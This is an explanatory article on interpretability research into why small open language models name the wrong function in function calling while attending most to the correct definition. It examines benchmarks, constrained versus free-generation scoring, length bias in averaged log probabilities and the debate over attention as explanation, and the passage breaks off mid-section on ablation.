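# Why language models call the wrong function while attending to the right one

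## How does a language model choose a function, and where can the choice go wrong?

Function calling lets a large language model, which on its own only produces text, operate other software. A developer who wants the model to check the weather or book a flight adds a list of functions to the prompt, with a name, description and set of parameters for each. When a request needs one of these functions, the model writes a call in an agreed format. The surrounding program runs the function and adds the result to the prompt, and the model continues from there. AI agents, which work through tasks in many steps, use function calls for almost everything they do outside the conversation.

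Language models sometimes name the wrong function. *Looking Is Not Picking* (Chen, 2026), a preprint from the Beijing Institute of Technology, reports that when a group of small open models chose wrongly, their attention was usually highest on the function they should have called. This seems to conflict with the natural guess that they overlooked the right function in a crowded list. How to interpret the finding depends on what attention is and on how much computation happens between attention and the written name.

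### From the request to the call

Take the request "Is it raining in Lisbon right now?" and a prompt that lists two functions:

```
get_current_weather(city)
    Returns the weather in a city at this moment.
get_weather_forecast(city, days)
    Returns the expected weather in a city for the coming days.
```

Each entry is a function definition, with a name, description and parameters. The correct function here is get_current_weather. The other is a distractor, the usual term for any function in the list that the request does not need. Chen uses this pair in controlled tests, where the distractors and the correct function come from the same small set of near-synonyms.

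Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often a few dozen. Each layer adds something to the running vector at every token position. This running vector is called the hidden state or, in many papers, the residual stream.

Part of each layer transforms the hidden state at each position by itself. The other part, attention, carries information from earlier positions to later ones, and it is the only route by which the words of a function definition can influence what the model writes after the prompt. A layer contains several attention heads that run side by side. At a given position, a head computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector at each position it can reach, which means its own position and the earlier ones. The comparison with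 position *j* yields a score *s_j*, and a function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights:

a_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_i exp(s_i)

Suppose a head can attend to only three positions, which hold "current", "forecast" and "Lisbon", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of the scores are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which sum to 11.107. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives attention weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the score for "current" rises from 2 to 3, the weights become 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. Because the weights always sum to 1, an increase at one position reduces the total weight on the others.

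The head then multiplies each position's value vector by that position's weight and adds up the results. The sum goes through one more matrix multiplication and then into the hidden state. The values matter as much as the weights. If one coordinate of the value vector is 1 at "current" and 4 at "forecast", then with the original weights "current" contributes 0.665 to that coordinate and "forecast" contributes 0.98, even though "current" has a much larger weight.

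The hidden state at the last position of the prompt has to hold whatever the model needs to begin its answer. After the final layer, the model multiplies this vector by a matrix to get a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Under greedy decoding, the model appends the token with the highest logit to the text, then repeats the process for the next token.

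Function names usually take several tokens, so the choice between two functions can happen partway through the name. A model might split two names into "get", "_current", "_weather" and "get", "_weather", "_forecast". Both start with "get", so the second token almost entirely determines which function the model calls. If "_weather" has a logit of 5.4 there and "_current" has 5.1, the model writes "_weather" and will probably go on to call the forecast function. The odds between those two tokens were only 57 to 43, but the finished call doesn't show how close they were.

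The decision readout is the computation that turns what the model has gathered from the prompt into the function name it writes. It includes the later layers' processing of the hidden state and the final step that converts that state to logits.

### Which mistakes count

A model could mishandle the Lisbon request in several ways:

- It names the wrong function from the list, get_weather_forecast.
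- It names the correct function but fills in a wrong argument, such as London for the city.
- It invents a name, say check_rain, that appears nowhere in the list.
- It makes no call and guesses at the weather.

A model can also make a needless call, for example by looking up the weather when the user has only said thank you. Chen's claim is about choosing the wrong function from the list, and the other errors can have different causes.

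A model can choose wrongly by inventing a function name. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, trace this error to naming habits in small models, which write a plausible name like those they often saw in training even though the prompt offers another. Stronger models seem largely free of the problem. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Tool Decathlon*, ran agents on 108 long tasks across 32 applications and found that the leading models invented few names, though every model produced errors during execution.

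A model may also call the wrong function because the right one is missing from its prompt, so the model can't attend to it or choose it. When there are too many functions to list, a separate search system often picks a few to show the model. *LiveMCPBench* (2025) tested agents with such a search step and found that half of the errors arose because the search system returned an unsuitable function.

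How often does a model with the correct function in front of it pick another? The best recent count comes from Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Atlas*. They gave 20 models 1,000 tasks on real services connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for offering functions to a model. Each task came with 6 to 37 functions, of which the solution needed between 2 and 8. An automated diagnosis then assigned one primary cause to each failed task. Across roughly 6,900 diagnosed failures, the shares were:

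| Primary cause of failure | Share |
|---|---|
| Wrong function | 9.0% |
| Malformed parameters | 6.9% |
| No call at all | 10.5% |
| Failure to recover from an error | 10.3% |
| Misunderstanding, early stopping, faulty synthesis and other reasoning failures | 63.3% |

So calling the wrong function accounts for a minority of failures in long tasks, from 14.1% for Kimi K2.5 down to 1.7% for Claude Opus 4.7. The share can change a lot between successive versions of a model. It fell from 11.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 1.7% for Claude Opus 4.7, and from 10.0% for GPT-5.4 to 4.0% for GPT-5.5. Since Claude Opus 4.7 passed 79.1% of the tasks, its 1.7% amounts to three or four tasks in a thousand, provided the diagnosis covered every failure. The true rate of wrong calls is probably higher, because Bandi and colleagues scored only the final answer and diagnosed only failed tasks. If a model called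 the wrong function, noticed and corrected itself, the error would not be counted.

### The tests and how they score a call

Most of the evidence on how models make this choice internally comes from simpler material. The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) is the standard test of function calling. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts curated and users contributed its functions and requests. A typical item pairs a question with one or more function definitions and an expected call. In an example reproduced in Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a player has a loaded die with a 60% chance of a six and asks for the probability of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The expected answer is calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6).

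That item offers a single function, so it tests only arguments. Studying selection requires the "multiple" category, where the model must pick one function from a list. In the original release, the list held two to four definitions. The later "live" portion draws on contributions from companies and open-source developers. The dataset card of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (2024) lists 1,037 "multiple" items in this portion, which researchers refer to by their file name, live_multiple. The live portion also has 875 items where no function fits and the model should not call one, and 41 where it should make some relevant call.

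Chen uses two other tests as a check on BFCL. The first consists of 294 tasks from Seal-Tools, a dataset of requests paired with function definitions. Each task needs one call, with five definitions to choose from. The second is tau-bench, which simulates a customer-service agent in conversation with a user. Small open models rarely finish its tasks. Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, completed 9.7% of the retail tasks when Lee and colleagues ran it. Chen therefore uses a script that moves each conversation along the correct path whatever the model answers. The scripted conversations come from the airline setting, which has 14 functions. This lets Chen study the choice at each of three or four steps, but it is much easier than a real conversation, in which an early mistake changes what follows.

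Scores on these tests depend on what the check compares. The most lenient check compares only the function's name with the expected one. BFCL's own check compares the whole call, after parsing it into an abstract syntax tree (AST), a structured form that separates the function name from its arguments and ignores spacing and punctuation. According to *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025), the checker compares the name and the parameters under strict rules for each data type, and if a request needs several calls, one bad call fails the item.

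Small models name the right function much more often than they write a fully correct call. When Chen let three of them (two Qwen2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B) write their calls freely on BFCL tasks, they named the correct function 92.9% of the time, but 28%, 67% or 77% of the calls were fully correct, depending on the model. Most errors in small models' calls are therefore in the arguments, and fixing wrong names would not correct them.

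Which function the model chooses can also depend on how the experimenter elicits the name. In free generation, the model writes the whole call itself. In constrained scoring, the experimenter feeds in each listed name, averages the log probabilities the model assigns to the name's tokens so that long names aren't penalized, and counts the highest-scoring name as the model's choice. The two methods can disagree. Suppose that after "get" the model gives "_current" a probability of 0.5 and "_weather" 0.4, that "_weather" follows "get_current" with probability 0.7, and that "_forecast" follows "get_weather" with probability 0.99. Greedy decoding takes "_current" first and writes "get_current_weather". Constrained scoring picks "get_weather_forecast", because the product of its probabilities is 0.396, compared with 0.35 for "get_current_weather".

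The scoring method substantially affects Chen's results. On the same 900 trials (300 BFCL tasks for each of three models), the models chose the correct function 78.0% of the time under constrained scoring and 92.9% under free generation. Chen's headline finding is based on the 198 failures under constrained scoring. Free generation produced only about 64 failures, so in at least two thirds of those 198 cases, the same model would have named the correct function if it had written the call freely.

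The strongest models make few errors on single calls of this kind. Patil and colleagues reported in 2025 that the best models excelled at them, but that memory, decisions that depend on changing circumstances, and long chains of steps remained open problems. Models still differ in their scores on the longer tasks of MCP-Atlas, where the top score was 82.2%, from Meta's Muse Spark.

The experiments that follow can't use the closed models among these, because their makers sell access to the output but keep the attention weights and hidden states on company servers. Researchers need the weights of the network itself, so they rely on open models, which in Chen's case range from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Chen still had to run these models in a slower way, because the fast serving program vLLM does not expose attention weights. Kimi K2.5, which has the highest share of wrong-function failures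 in MCP-Atlas, is also open, so researchers could in principle look inside a model that makes this mistake on realistic tasks.

### Three places where the choice can fail

The prompt may present the function badly, with an opaque name or a description that overlaps with another function's. Lee and colleagues have some evidence for this. They asked each model 32 times to propose a name for a function from its description, then used the name that the proposals clustered around most tightly. Figlet, for example, became ascii_converter. With the new names, Llama 3.1 8B invented 80.0% fewer functions on MetaTool, another test of function selection. It also confused similar functions 24.0% less often and picked unrelated ones 18.8% less often.

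Those last two figures are the relevant ones here, and in both, about three quarters or more of the wrong choices remain. The improvement is also hard to interpret, because a new name changes both what the model reads and what it has to write. A familiar name may simply be easier to write, so an improvement after renaming doesn't show that the problem was in the reading.

The model may also attend too little to the correct function's definition, even when that definition is clear. Every extra function in the list competes for the same total attention weight, and a distractor that shares words with the request may draw more of it. The hidden state at the end of the prompt would then contain little about the correct function, so the later layers would be using the wrong information.

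The remaining candidate is the decision readout. In this case, attention reaches the correct definition and retrieves information from it, but the later computation still gives the wrong name the higher logit. In the Lisbon example, the hidden state would encode that the user wants the weather now, but "_weather" would still get a higher logit than "_current".

These accounts make different predictions about wrong choices. One of the tests uses a probe, a simple classifier trained to decode a fact, such as which function is correct, from the model's hidden state.

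| Where the fault lies | Attention is highest on | Rewording or reordering the prompt | A probe finds the correct function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | either function | corrects many errors | seldom, until the prompt improves |
| Attention | a distractor | helps if it draws attention to the correct definition | seldom |
| Decision readout | the correct function | corrects few errors | often |

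The table leaves out one experiment, in which a researcher artificially raises the attention scores of the correct definition. If the model then names the correct function, the original error could have come from either too little attention to that definition or a faulty readout. Chen expects this result from a faulty readout because the correct definition already leads by a small margin, the later layers give that margin too little weight, and a larger margin compensates for this. Telling the two explanations apart therefore depends mostly on measuring attention before the intervention.

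The accounts can also be true together. If two functions have nearly identical descriptions, the model could attend to the correct definition and its later layers could still have too little information to separate the names. Either a better prompt or a better readout would then fix the error. The readout account is the least specific of the three. High attention on the correct definition together with a wrong name rules out simple neglect, but the error could still arise in the value vectors, the later layers or the final logits.

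## Does the model attend to the correct function when it names the wrong one?

It usually does, according to Chen. In 198 failures by three small models, attention was highest on the correct function's definition 80% of the time, compared with 21% by chance. But these failures occurred under constrained scoring, and in at least 131 of them the same model names the correct function under free generation. Much of the apparent gap between attention and choice may therefore come from how the experimenter elicits the choice.

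### From attention weights to one number per function

A model produces many attention weights for each prompt. In the 40 BFCL tasks Chen used to time the method, the median prompt was 228 tokens long. At the last position of such a prompt, every head in every layer has 228 weights.

To get one number per function, Chen treats each function definition as a segment. Software finds the definition's text in the prompt and works out which tokens belong to it, including those of the name, the description and the parameters. For a given head and position, Chen's method adds up the weights on all of those tokens. It then averages the sums over the heads in a layer and over the positions under study. For layer ℓ and definition S, the result is

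m_ℓ(S) = (1 / (H · |Q|)) · Σ_h Σ_{q in Q} Σ_{k in S} A_{ℓ,h}(q, k)

H is the number of heads in the layer, Q is the set of positions under study, and A_{ℓ,h}(q, k) is the weight that head h gives to position k from position q. Averaging m_ℓ(S) over all layers gives M(S), the average share of attention that goes to the definition. Chen calls this quantity Harness Attention Allocation, where the "harness" is the system prompt that lists the functions.

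The attention margin compares the correct function with the distractors:

attention margin = M(correct definition) − average of M over the distractors' definitions

We can return to the Lisbon request with a toy model that has two layers of two heads each, looking only at the last position of the prompt. Suppose one head gives the four tokens of a definition weights of 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. These add up to 0.10, which is the first entry below. The other entries are calculated the same way.

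| | get_current_weather (correct) | get_weather_forecast (distractor) |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, head 1 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Layer 1, head 2 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Layer 2, head 1 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Layer 2, head 2 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.05 |

The attention margin is 0.04. Half of the correct definition's total comes from a single head, and the average hides this.

Real margins are about as small. In Chen's controlled tests with six functions, the average margin was 0.045 when the correct function came first in the list, 0.027 in the middle and 0.041 at the end. The correct definition therefore received three to five percentage points more of the total attention than the average distractor. The models almost always chose correctly in these tests, wherever the correct function was in the list.

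A positive margin doesn't guarantee that attention is highest on the correct function. If the correct definition gets 0.08 and three distractors get 0.10, 0.01 and 0.01, the distractors average 0.04 and the margin is also 0.04, yet one distractor gets more attention than the correct function. Chen therefore calculates the 80% figure by ranking all the definitions by M and counting how often the correct one comes first, instead of using the margin.

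The ranking is also biased toward long definitions, because the method adds up attention weights without dividing by the definition's length. A definition of 120 tokens with an average weight of 0.001 gets a total of 0.12. One of 40 tokens with an average weight of 0.002 gets only 0.08, although each of its tokens receives twice as much attention on average. In Hugging Face's *bfcl v4 single turn live*, a copy of BFCL's live portion, the lists of definitions range from 567 to about 21,100 characters. If the correct function tends to have a longer definition than its distractors, it will often rank first for that reason alone.

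Attention sinks are a smaller worry. Models often put a large share of their attention on the first token of the prompt, whatever that token is, which leaves less for everything else. Chen records this share separately and relies on the comparison between definitions to cancel its effect. Within one head, a larger sink scales down every definition's share by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same but the margin shrinks. If a sink halves shares of 0.10 and 0.06, the margin falls from 0.04 to 0.02.

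### Attention before the answer and during it

The choice of positions in the set Q strongly affects how the measurement can be interpreted. Q can contain only the last token of the prompt. At that point the model has read the request and every definition but has written nothing, so the measurement can't reflect a name it has already produced. Q can instead contain all the tokens of the answer. Chen does this by letting the model write its call, then running the prompt and the call through the model again to collect the weights.

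Attention from answer tokens partly results from the choice of function. While a model is copying a function's name into its call, some heads attend to that name in the prompt. To fill in the arguments, the model then needs the parameters of the function it has just named. If a model has written "get_weather_forecast(" in response to the Lisbon request, attending to the forecast function's "days" parameter would help it complete the call, even if the current-weather function had more attention a moment earlier.

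Chen's 80% figure comes from the last prompt token, so copying can't explain it. The paper's strongest statistical link between margins and errors comes from the answer tokens.

According to Chen, the closest earlier measure comes from *MindGuard* (2025), a study of attacks that hide malicious instructions in a function's description. Like Chen's measure, it compares the attention that different functions' definitions receive, after filtering out attention sinks. In ordinary calls, attention concentrated on the user's request and the called function's definition. In successful attacks, a function that the model did not call also drew strong attention, and the link from the user's request was weak. *MindGuard* treats attention as a practical signal for tracing a call back to its sources and does not claim to give a full causal explanation.

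In ordinary calls, the model chooses the function it attends to most. The failures Chen reports look like an exception, because the model attends most to one function and chooses another. Whether they are an exception depends on what counts as the model's choice.

### The result on 198 failures

Chen gave each of the three models 300 tasks from the live_multiple file, less than a third of the total. *BFCL-v3*, part of the documentation for the testing program EvalScope, lists 1,053 tasks in the file, and the dataset card lists slightly fewer. Under constrained scoring, the three models together made 702 correct choices and 198 wrong ones.

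| Model | Failures | Attention highest on the correct function | Chance | Less attention on the correct function than on the chosen one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 56 | 71% | 24% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83 | 86% | 20% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59 | 80% | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 198 | 80% | 21% | 10% |

The last column compares attention to only the correct function and the wrong one the model chose. The percentages correspond to 158 failures in which the correct function had the most attention of any function and 20 in which it had less than the chosen one. In the remaining 20 or so, it had more than the chosen one but less than a third function.

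These numbers count against the simplest version of the attention account, in which a distractor draws the model's attention away and the model then names that distractor. This could have happened in at most about one failure in ten, or closer to one in six for the smallest model.

The 21% baseline is easier to beat than it looks. It is the average of one divided by the number of functions listed, which assumes that every definition is equally likely to rank first. But long definitions have an advantage, for the reason given above. The correct definition will also tend to share words with the request, and heads that match words would raise its total whether or not the model was about to choose it. A tougher test would check how often the longest definition, or the one that shares the most words with the request, is the correct one in these 198 trials. Chen doesn't report either number.

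The paper also doesn't give the share for the 702 successes. If attention was highest on the correct function in, say, 97% of successes, the 80% in failures would be a marked drop, and weak attention might have contributed to many of the failures. If the share was also about 80% in successes, the ranking would have little to do with whether the model chose correctly.

The 198 failures are also not independent. Each task can appear up to three times, once per model, and many tasks share a list of functions. In Hugging Face's copy, fifteen consecutive requests on different subjects have a list that opens with the same weather function. A quirk in one such list could produce a cluster of failures. But the gap between 80% and 21% is very wide and appears in all three models, so sampling error is unlikely to explain it.

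### Failures still have smaller margins

The correct function can get more attention than any other function and still get less than it does in successful calls. Suppose that in a typical success it gets 0.09 and the average distractor gets 0.03, while in a typical failure the figures are 0.06 and 0.05. The correct function ranks first in both cases, but its margin over the average distractor falls from 0.06 to 0.01.

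Chen finds that failures tend to have smaller margins than successes. A random BFCL failure has a smaller margin than a random success 78.7% of the time when the margin is measured at the last prompt token, and 89.3% of the time when it is measured at the answer token. (This statistic is the AUROC, and 50% would mean no relationship.) In the controlled tests, the corresponding values were 60.3% and 75.1%. The last-prompt-token figures are the relevant ones for finding the cause of an error, because the answer-token figures partly reflect a choice the model has already made.

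Chen notes that the difference is between distributions and doesn't mean that the correct function was neglected in any particular failure. Chen blames the later layers for the errors, but the same numbers would also fit a milder version of the attention account, in which the correct definition gets more attention than a distractor, but not enough more for the later layers to separate the two reliably. In that case, a larger share of attention would have prevented the error.

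The AUROC figures come from a run in which the models wrote their calls freely, while the 198 failures come from constrained scoring, so the two results seem to describe different sets of errors. This is unclear, however, because one sentence in the paper defines "success" throughout that part as constrained name selection.

### What the 198 failures are

When Chen let the models generate freely on the same 300 tasks, Qwen2.5 1.5B gave the correct name 89.3% of the time, Qwen2.5 7B 94.3% and Llama 3.1 8B 94.0%, or 92.6% overall. For each model, these rates set a lower limit on how many of the 198 failures would disappear under free generation. The last two columns below are calculated from Chen's percentages and do not appear in the paper.

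| Model | Wrong under constrained scoring | Wrong under free generation | Constrained failures the model must get right when writing freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 56 | 32 | at least 24 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83 | 17 | at least 66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59 | 18 | at least 41 |
| All three | 198 | 67 | at least 131 |

The minimum of 131 assumes that all 67 free-generation failures are among the 198. If some are not, the number is higher. Using the separate run that gave the 92.9% rate would raise the minimum to 134.

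The 67 may overstate how often the models choose the wrong function from the list. A model that writes freely can also invent a name, make no call or use a format that the checking program can't read. According to *Live API-Bench* (2025), BFCL's error script separates invented names from wrong names on the list. Chen's free-generation rate counts only whether the name is correct, so all of these errors lower it. In constrained scoring, the only possible error is choosing the wrong listed function, because the experimenter supplies every candidate from the list. It is therefore odd that constrained scoring produces three times as many failures.

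The gap between constrained scoring and free generation varies between models. Qwen2.5 7B does better than Qwen2.5 1.5B under free generation but worse under constrained scoring, at 72.3% against 81.3%. The same happens on Seal-Tools, where the 7B model scores 71.4% and the 1.5B model 79.6% under constrained scoring, although the larger model again does better under free generation. Over all three models, Seal-Tools gives about 213 constrained failures and 70 free-generation failures, so at least 143 of the 213 are tasks the model gets right when it writes freely. Constrained scoring is probably picking up something other than the ability to select functions, since it seems unlikely that the larger model is worse at selecting them but recovers when it writes.

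Results from the official BFCL test are consistent with this. *ToLeaP* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5 7B made entirely correct calls, including arguments, on 74.9% of live_multiple tasks. That is higher than the 72.3% Chen found for the name alone under constrained scoring. The comparison is rough because the two used different prompts and numbers of tasks, but getting only the name right should be much easier.

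For a given prompt, attention at the last prompt token is the same however the experimenter elicits the function name. Of the 158 failures in which the correct function had the most attention, at most 67 are also failures when the model writes its own answer. In the other 91 or more, the model writes the correct name, so attention and behaviour agree, as one would expect from *MindGuard*, and the cases count as failures only under constrained scoring.

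The per-model figures also fit this reading. At least 43% of Qwen2.5 1.5B's constrained failures are cases it gets right in its own writing, compared with at least 69% for Llama 3.1 8B and at least 80% for Qwen2.5 7B. The share of these failures with the most attention on the correct function rises in the same order, from 71% to 80% to 86%. We would expect this order if attention simply tracked what the model would write, but three models are far too few to establish a relationship.

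### How averaging can reverse a choice

One likely reason constrained scoring produces so many extra failures is the way it handles names of different lengths. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) explains that if an experimenter adds up the log probabilities of an answer's tokens, the choice may often default to the shortest answer. Chen and many others therefore average the log probabilities.

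Averaging can introduce the opposite bias. Suppose a request needs a function called "search", which is a single token, and the model gives it a probability of 0.6. A distractor has a four-token name whose tokens have probabilities of 0.3, 0.95, 0.99 and 0.99. Once the model has written the first token of that name, the rest is almost certain.

| | "search" | Four-token distractor |
|---|---|---|
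| Probability of the whole name | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Sum of log probabilities | −0.51 | −1.28 |
| Average per token | −0.51 | −0.32 |

Under greedy decoding the model writes "search", because its first token has a probability of 0.6, compared with 0.3 for the distractor's. The whole name is also more than twice as probable as the distractor. But constrained scoring records a failure because the distractor has a higher per-token average. Its last three tokens are easy to predict, and they raise its average even though the choice depended only on the first token.

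This can happen over a wide range of probabilities. If the correct function has a one-token name with probability *q*, and a distractor's name has *m* tokens of which only the first, with probability *p*, is uncertain, the distractor has the higher average whenever *p* > *q*^*m*. For *q* = 0.6 and *m* = 4, the threshold is 0.13, so the distractor could be chosen even when it is less than a quarter as probable as the correct function.

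Chen's version scores the name together with its opening parenthesis, as in "search(". This is sensible because the parenthesis marks the end of the name. Without it, "get_weather" would also be the beginning of "get_weather_forecast". The parenthesis also gives the short name an easily predicted second token of its own. If the parenthesis has a probability of 0.99 in both cases, the averages become −0.260 for "search(" and −0.257 for the distractor. The distractor still scores slightly higher, so the parenthesis reduces the bias without removing it.

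The same averaging affects what Chen calls the probability of the correct function, which is a softmax over the average scores of the listed names. In the example without the parenthesis, this softmax would give 45% for "search" and 55% for the distractor. Comparing the probabilities of the two whole names would give 68% and 32%.

Researchers have seen the long-answer bias in other settings. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) tested whether language models prefer the grammatically correct form of a verb. It compared sums with averages for verbs whose singular form had two tokens and whose plural had one. After early training, the two-token form always had the higher average. The paper concludes that averaging "appears to be too strong" a correction.

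This problem could easily arise in Live_multiple because its function names vary a lot in length. The expected answers shown in Hugging Face's copy include "sub", "add" and "multiply" as well as "duck_duck_go.search" and "OpenWeatherMap.get_current_weather". The bias doesn't always work against the correct function. In the first task, a customer wants a larger latte with coconut milk, and the list includes "ChaFod", which changes a food order, and the correct "ChaDri.change_drink". Averaging would probably help the correct function here, because its name is longer and the last part is easy to predict. Across the whole set, averaging could add some failures and remove others. Chen doesn't break down the 198 by name length, so we can't tell how many of them are due to this bias.

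### How forcing a format can change the choice

Length is probably only part of the explanation. Constrained scoring uses teacher forcing, so the experimenter places each function name directly after the prompt. A model that has learned to write its calls in another format, such as a JSON object that opens with a brace, may give every function name a very low probability at that point.

This would make the length bias much worse. Suppose the model gives the brace a probability of 0.98, "search" 0.012 and the first token of the four-token distractor 0.006. "search" is still twice as likely as the distractor's first token. But with the parenthesis included, the average log probabilities per token are about −2.2 for "search(" and −1.0 for the distractor, so the distractor wins easily. When every name is an unlikely way to start, the average mostly favours longer names, because they spread the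 low log probability of the first token over more tokens. Chen doesn't report how much probability the models gave to starting with a function name, so it isn't clear how close the experiment came to this case.

In Chen's test of complete calls, all three models produced fewer correct calls when the correct name was forced and they wrote only the arguments than when they wrote the whole call. Chen calls this loss an artefact of teacher forcing, which "pulls the model out of its native call format". Chen therefore does not recommend constrained scoring to developers, and labels the 198 failures as failures of constrained name selection. Chen also reports the free-generation rate, but notes that it overstates how well models call functions, because a call with the right name can have wrong arguments.

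That last remark is true, but it doesn't answer this objection. Chen's claim is about which function the model names, so the free-generation rate is the natural comparison. The paper treats the forced format as a problem for function arguments and doesn't consider whether it also makes the model name the wrong function.

*Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) reports a similar gap between scoring and generating in very small language models answering multiple-choice questions. After being trained to write the label of the right answer, the models were consistently less accurate when used to rank the full text of the answers by log probability. Ranking accuracy also depended on how the log probabilities were normalised. Dividing by the number of characters often worked better than averaging over tokens on two of the datasets, though not everywhere. Training had improved the models' ability to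 write the correct label in the expected format, but had not reliably improved how they ranked the answers.

Constrained scoring still has advantages. Every trial ends with a name from the list, so no answers are lost to formatting errors. Each function also gets a numerical score, so an experimenter can see whether an intervention has made the correct function slightly more likely even when the final choice stays the same. The scores also come from the model's own probabilities. If the correct one-token name in the example had a probability of 0.95, no rival could have overtaken it, so a reversal caused by length alone suggests that the model did not strongly favor the correct name. Some of the 198 may be cases like this, in which the model favors the correct function only slightly.

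An experiment can also control the format and still let the model choose the function. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) begins the answer with the opening of a JSON object, up to the point where the function's name goes. The model then writes the name, and a trial counts as correct only if the full name matches. With 15 synthetic functions to choose from and no intervention, eight models of 4 to 27 billion parameters named the requested function in 80% to 100% of trials. This set-up avoids both the unfamiliar opening and the averaging. Repeating Chen's attention measurement on errors from a similar set-up would be a much cleaner test.

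### The missing overlap

A simpler check, which needs no new experiment, would be to count how many of the 67 free-generation failures are also among the 198 constrained ones, and to see where attention was highest in those shared cases. Chen has results for the same tasks under both methods but doesn't report this comparison. The paper does report a similar overlap between the failures that two interventions correct.

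The published totals are consistent with a wide range of answers. In about 40 of the 198 failures, the correct function did not have the most attention. Suppose all 67 free-generation failures are among the 198. Then the correct function had the most attention in anywhere from about 27 of the 67 (40%), if all 40 exceptions are free-generation failures, to all 67, if none are. If fewer than 67 are shared, the range is wider. A share near 40% would be above chance, but the model would have attended more to some other function in most real wrong calls. A share of 80% or more would support Chen's claim in the cases that matter most, those where the model itself writes the wrong name.

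## What can attention weights show about what a model used?

Attention weights show where a model could have taken information from. On their own, they don't show how much it took or whether that information affected the output. If the fault lies in the decision readout, as in Chen's account, the model must have put a high weight on the correct definition and also carried useful information from it to the position where the answer starts. Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights can be evidence of that transfer.

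### The dispute over attention as explanation

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) studied classifiers built on a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word and keeps a hidden state for each word. A single attention layer combined these states into a prediction. The tasks included judging film reviews, finding diagnoses in hospital notes and answering questions. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and moving attention to different words should change the output.

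They compared attention's ranking of the words with rankings from two other measures. One was the gradient, which gives the effect of a very small change to a word, and the other was the change in output when they deleted the word. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. On IMDB film reviews, attention had an average correlation of about 0.44 with the gradients and 0.34 with the deletions. On one of the question-answering tasks, both correlations were about zero. The gradients and the deletions agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either.

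They then changed the weights and kept everything else fixed. For each text they shuffled the weights 100 times. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). In one negative film review, the word "waste" had a high weight. The search found an alternative that put the weight on "was" instead, and the model's output stayed at 0.01. Such alternatives existed for many texts. The main exception was hospital notes the model had classed as diabetic, where changing the weights did change the output, probably because a few words in those notes are decisive.

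Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but objected to the altered weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, bypassing the part of the network that computes attention, which was trained together with the rest. An average IMDB review has 179 words, and the classifier reduces them to one number, so it is unsurprising that many different weightings give the same number, but a trained model might never produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide one of several possible explanations for a prediction.

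"Attention is not not Explanation" proposes four tests. In one, the researchers forced the model to weight every word equally. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on a news-topic task, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on a diabetes task. The model hardly needs its attention weights for the news task, so we can't learn much from shuffling them there. In another test, they trained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies without any attempt to distort it. It varied a lot for medical notes from patients without diabetes.

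The other two tests go together. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second model to match the first one's predictions with attention as different as possible. This partly worked. On IMDB, a second model scored as well as the original with clearly different attention, although the difference was smaller than Jain and Wallace had found by treating each text separately. They then imposed various sets of weights on a simpler network that sees each word in isolation, and measured how well it could learn the task (F1 scores):

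| Weights imposed on the simpler network | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from the second, divergent model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original model's weights helped a different network, so they contain information about which words matter. The divergent weights did much worse on every task except anemia. But because a divergent model exists, attention can't be read as the only true account of how a prediction came about. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation, which a person would find convincing, or a faithful one, which describes what the model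 computed.

Chen's claim is about where in the computation the error arises, so it needs a faithful explanation. Chen responds that the 2019 objection does not apply because the paper also manipulates attention. That is a fair defence of the interventions, but the objection does apply to the finding that attention was highest on the correct function in 80% of failures, because that finding comes from observing attention without manipulating it.

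Language models also differ from the 2019 classifiers, in which each hidden state already contained information from neighbouring words before the attention layer. That is one reason equal weights could work so well. In a language model, information from a function definition can reach the answer only through attention. Zero attention to a definition would therefore be strong evidence that the model ignored it, but high attention is much weaker evidence that the model used it.

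### Attention compared with ablation in current models

Ablation is a more direct test of use. The researcher removes part of the prompt and measures how much less likely the model's answer becomes. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) checked whether attention weights can predict the result of an ablation. They asked models to summarise news articles and answer questions about documents, then blocked attention to random parts of the text and recorded how the probability of the original answer changed.

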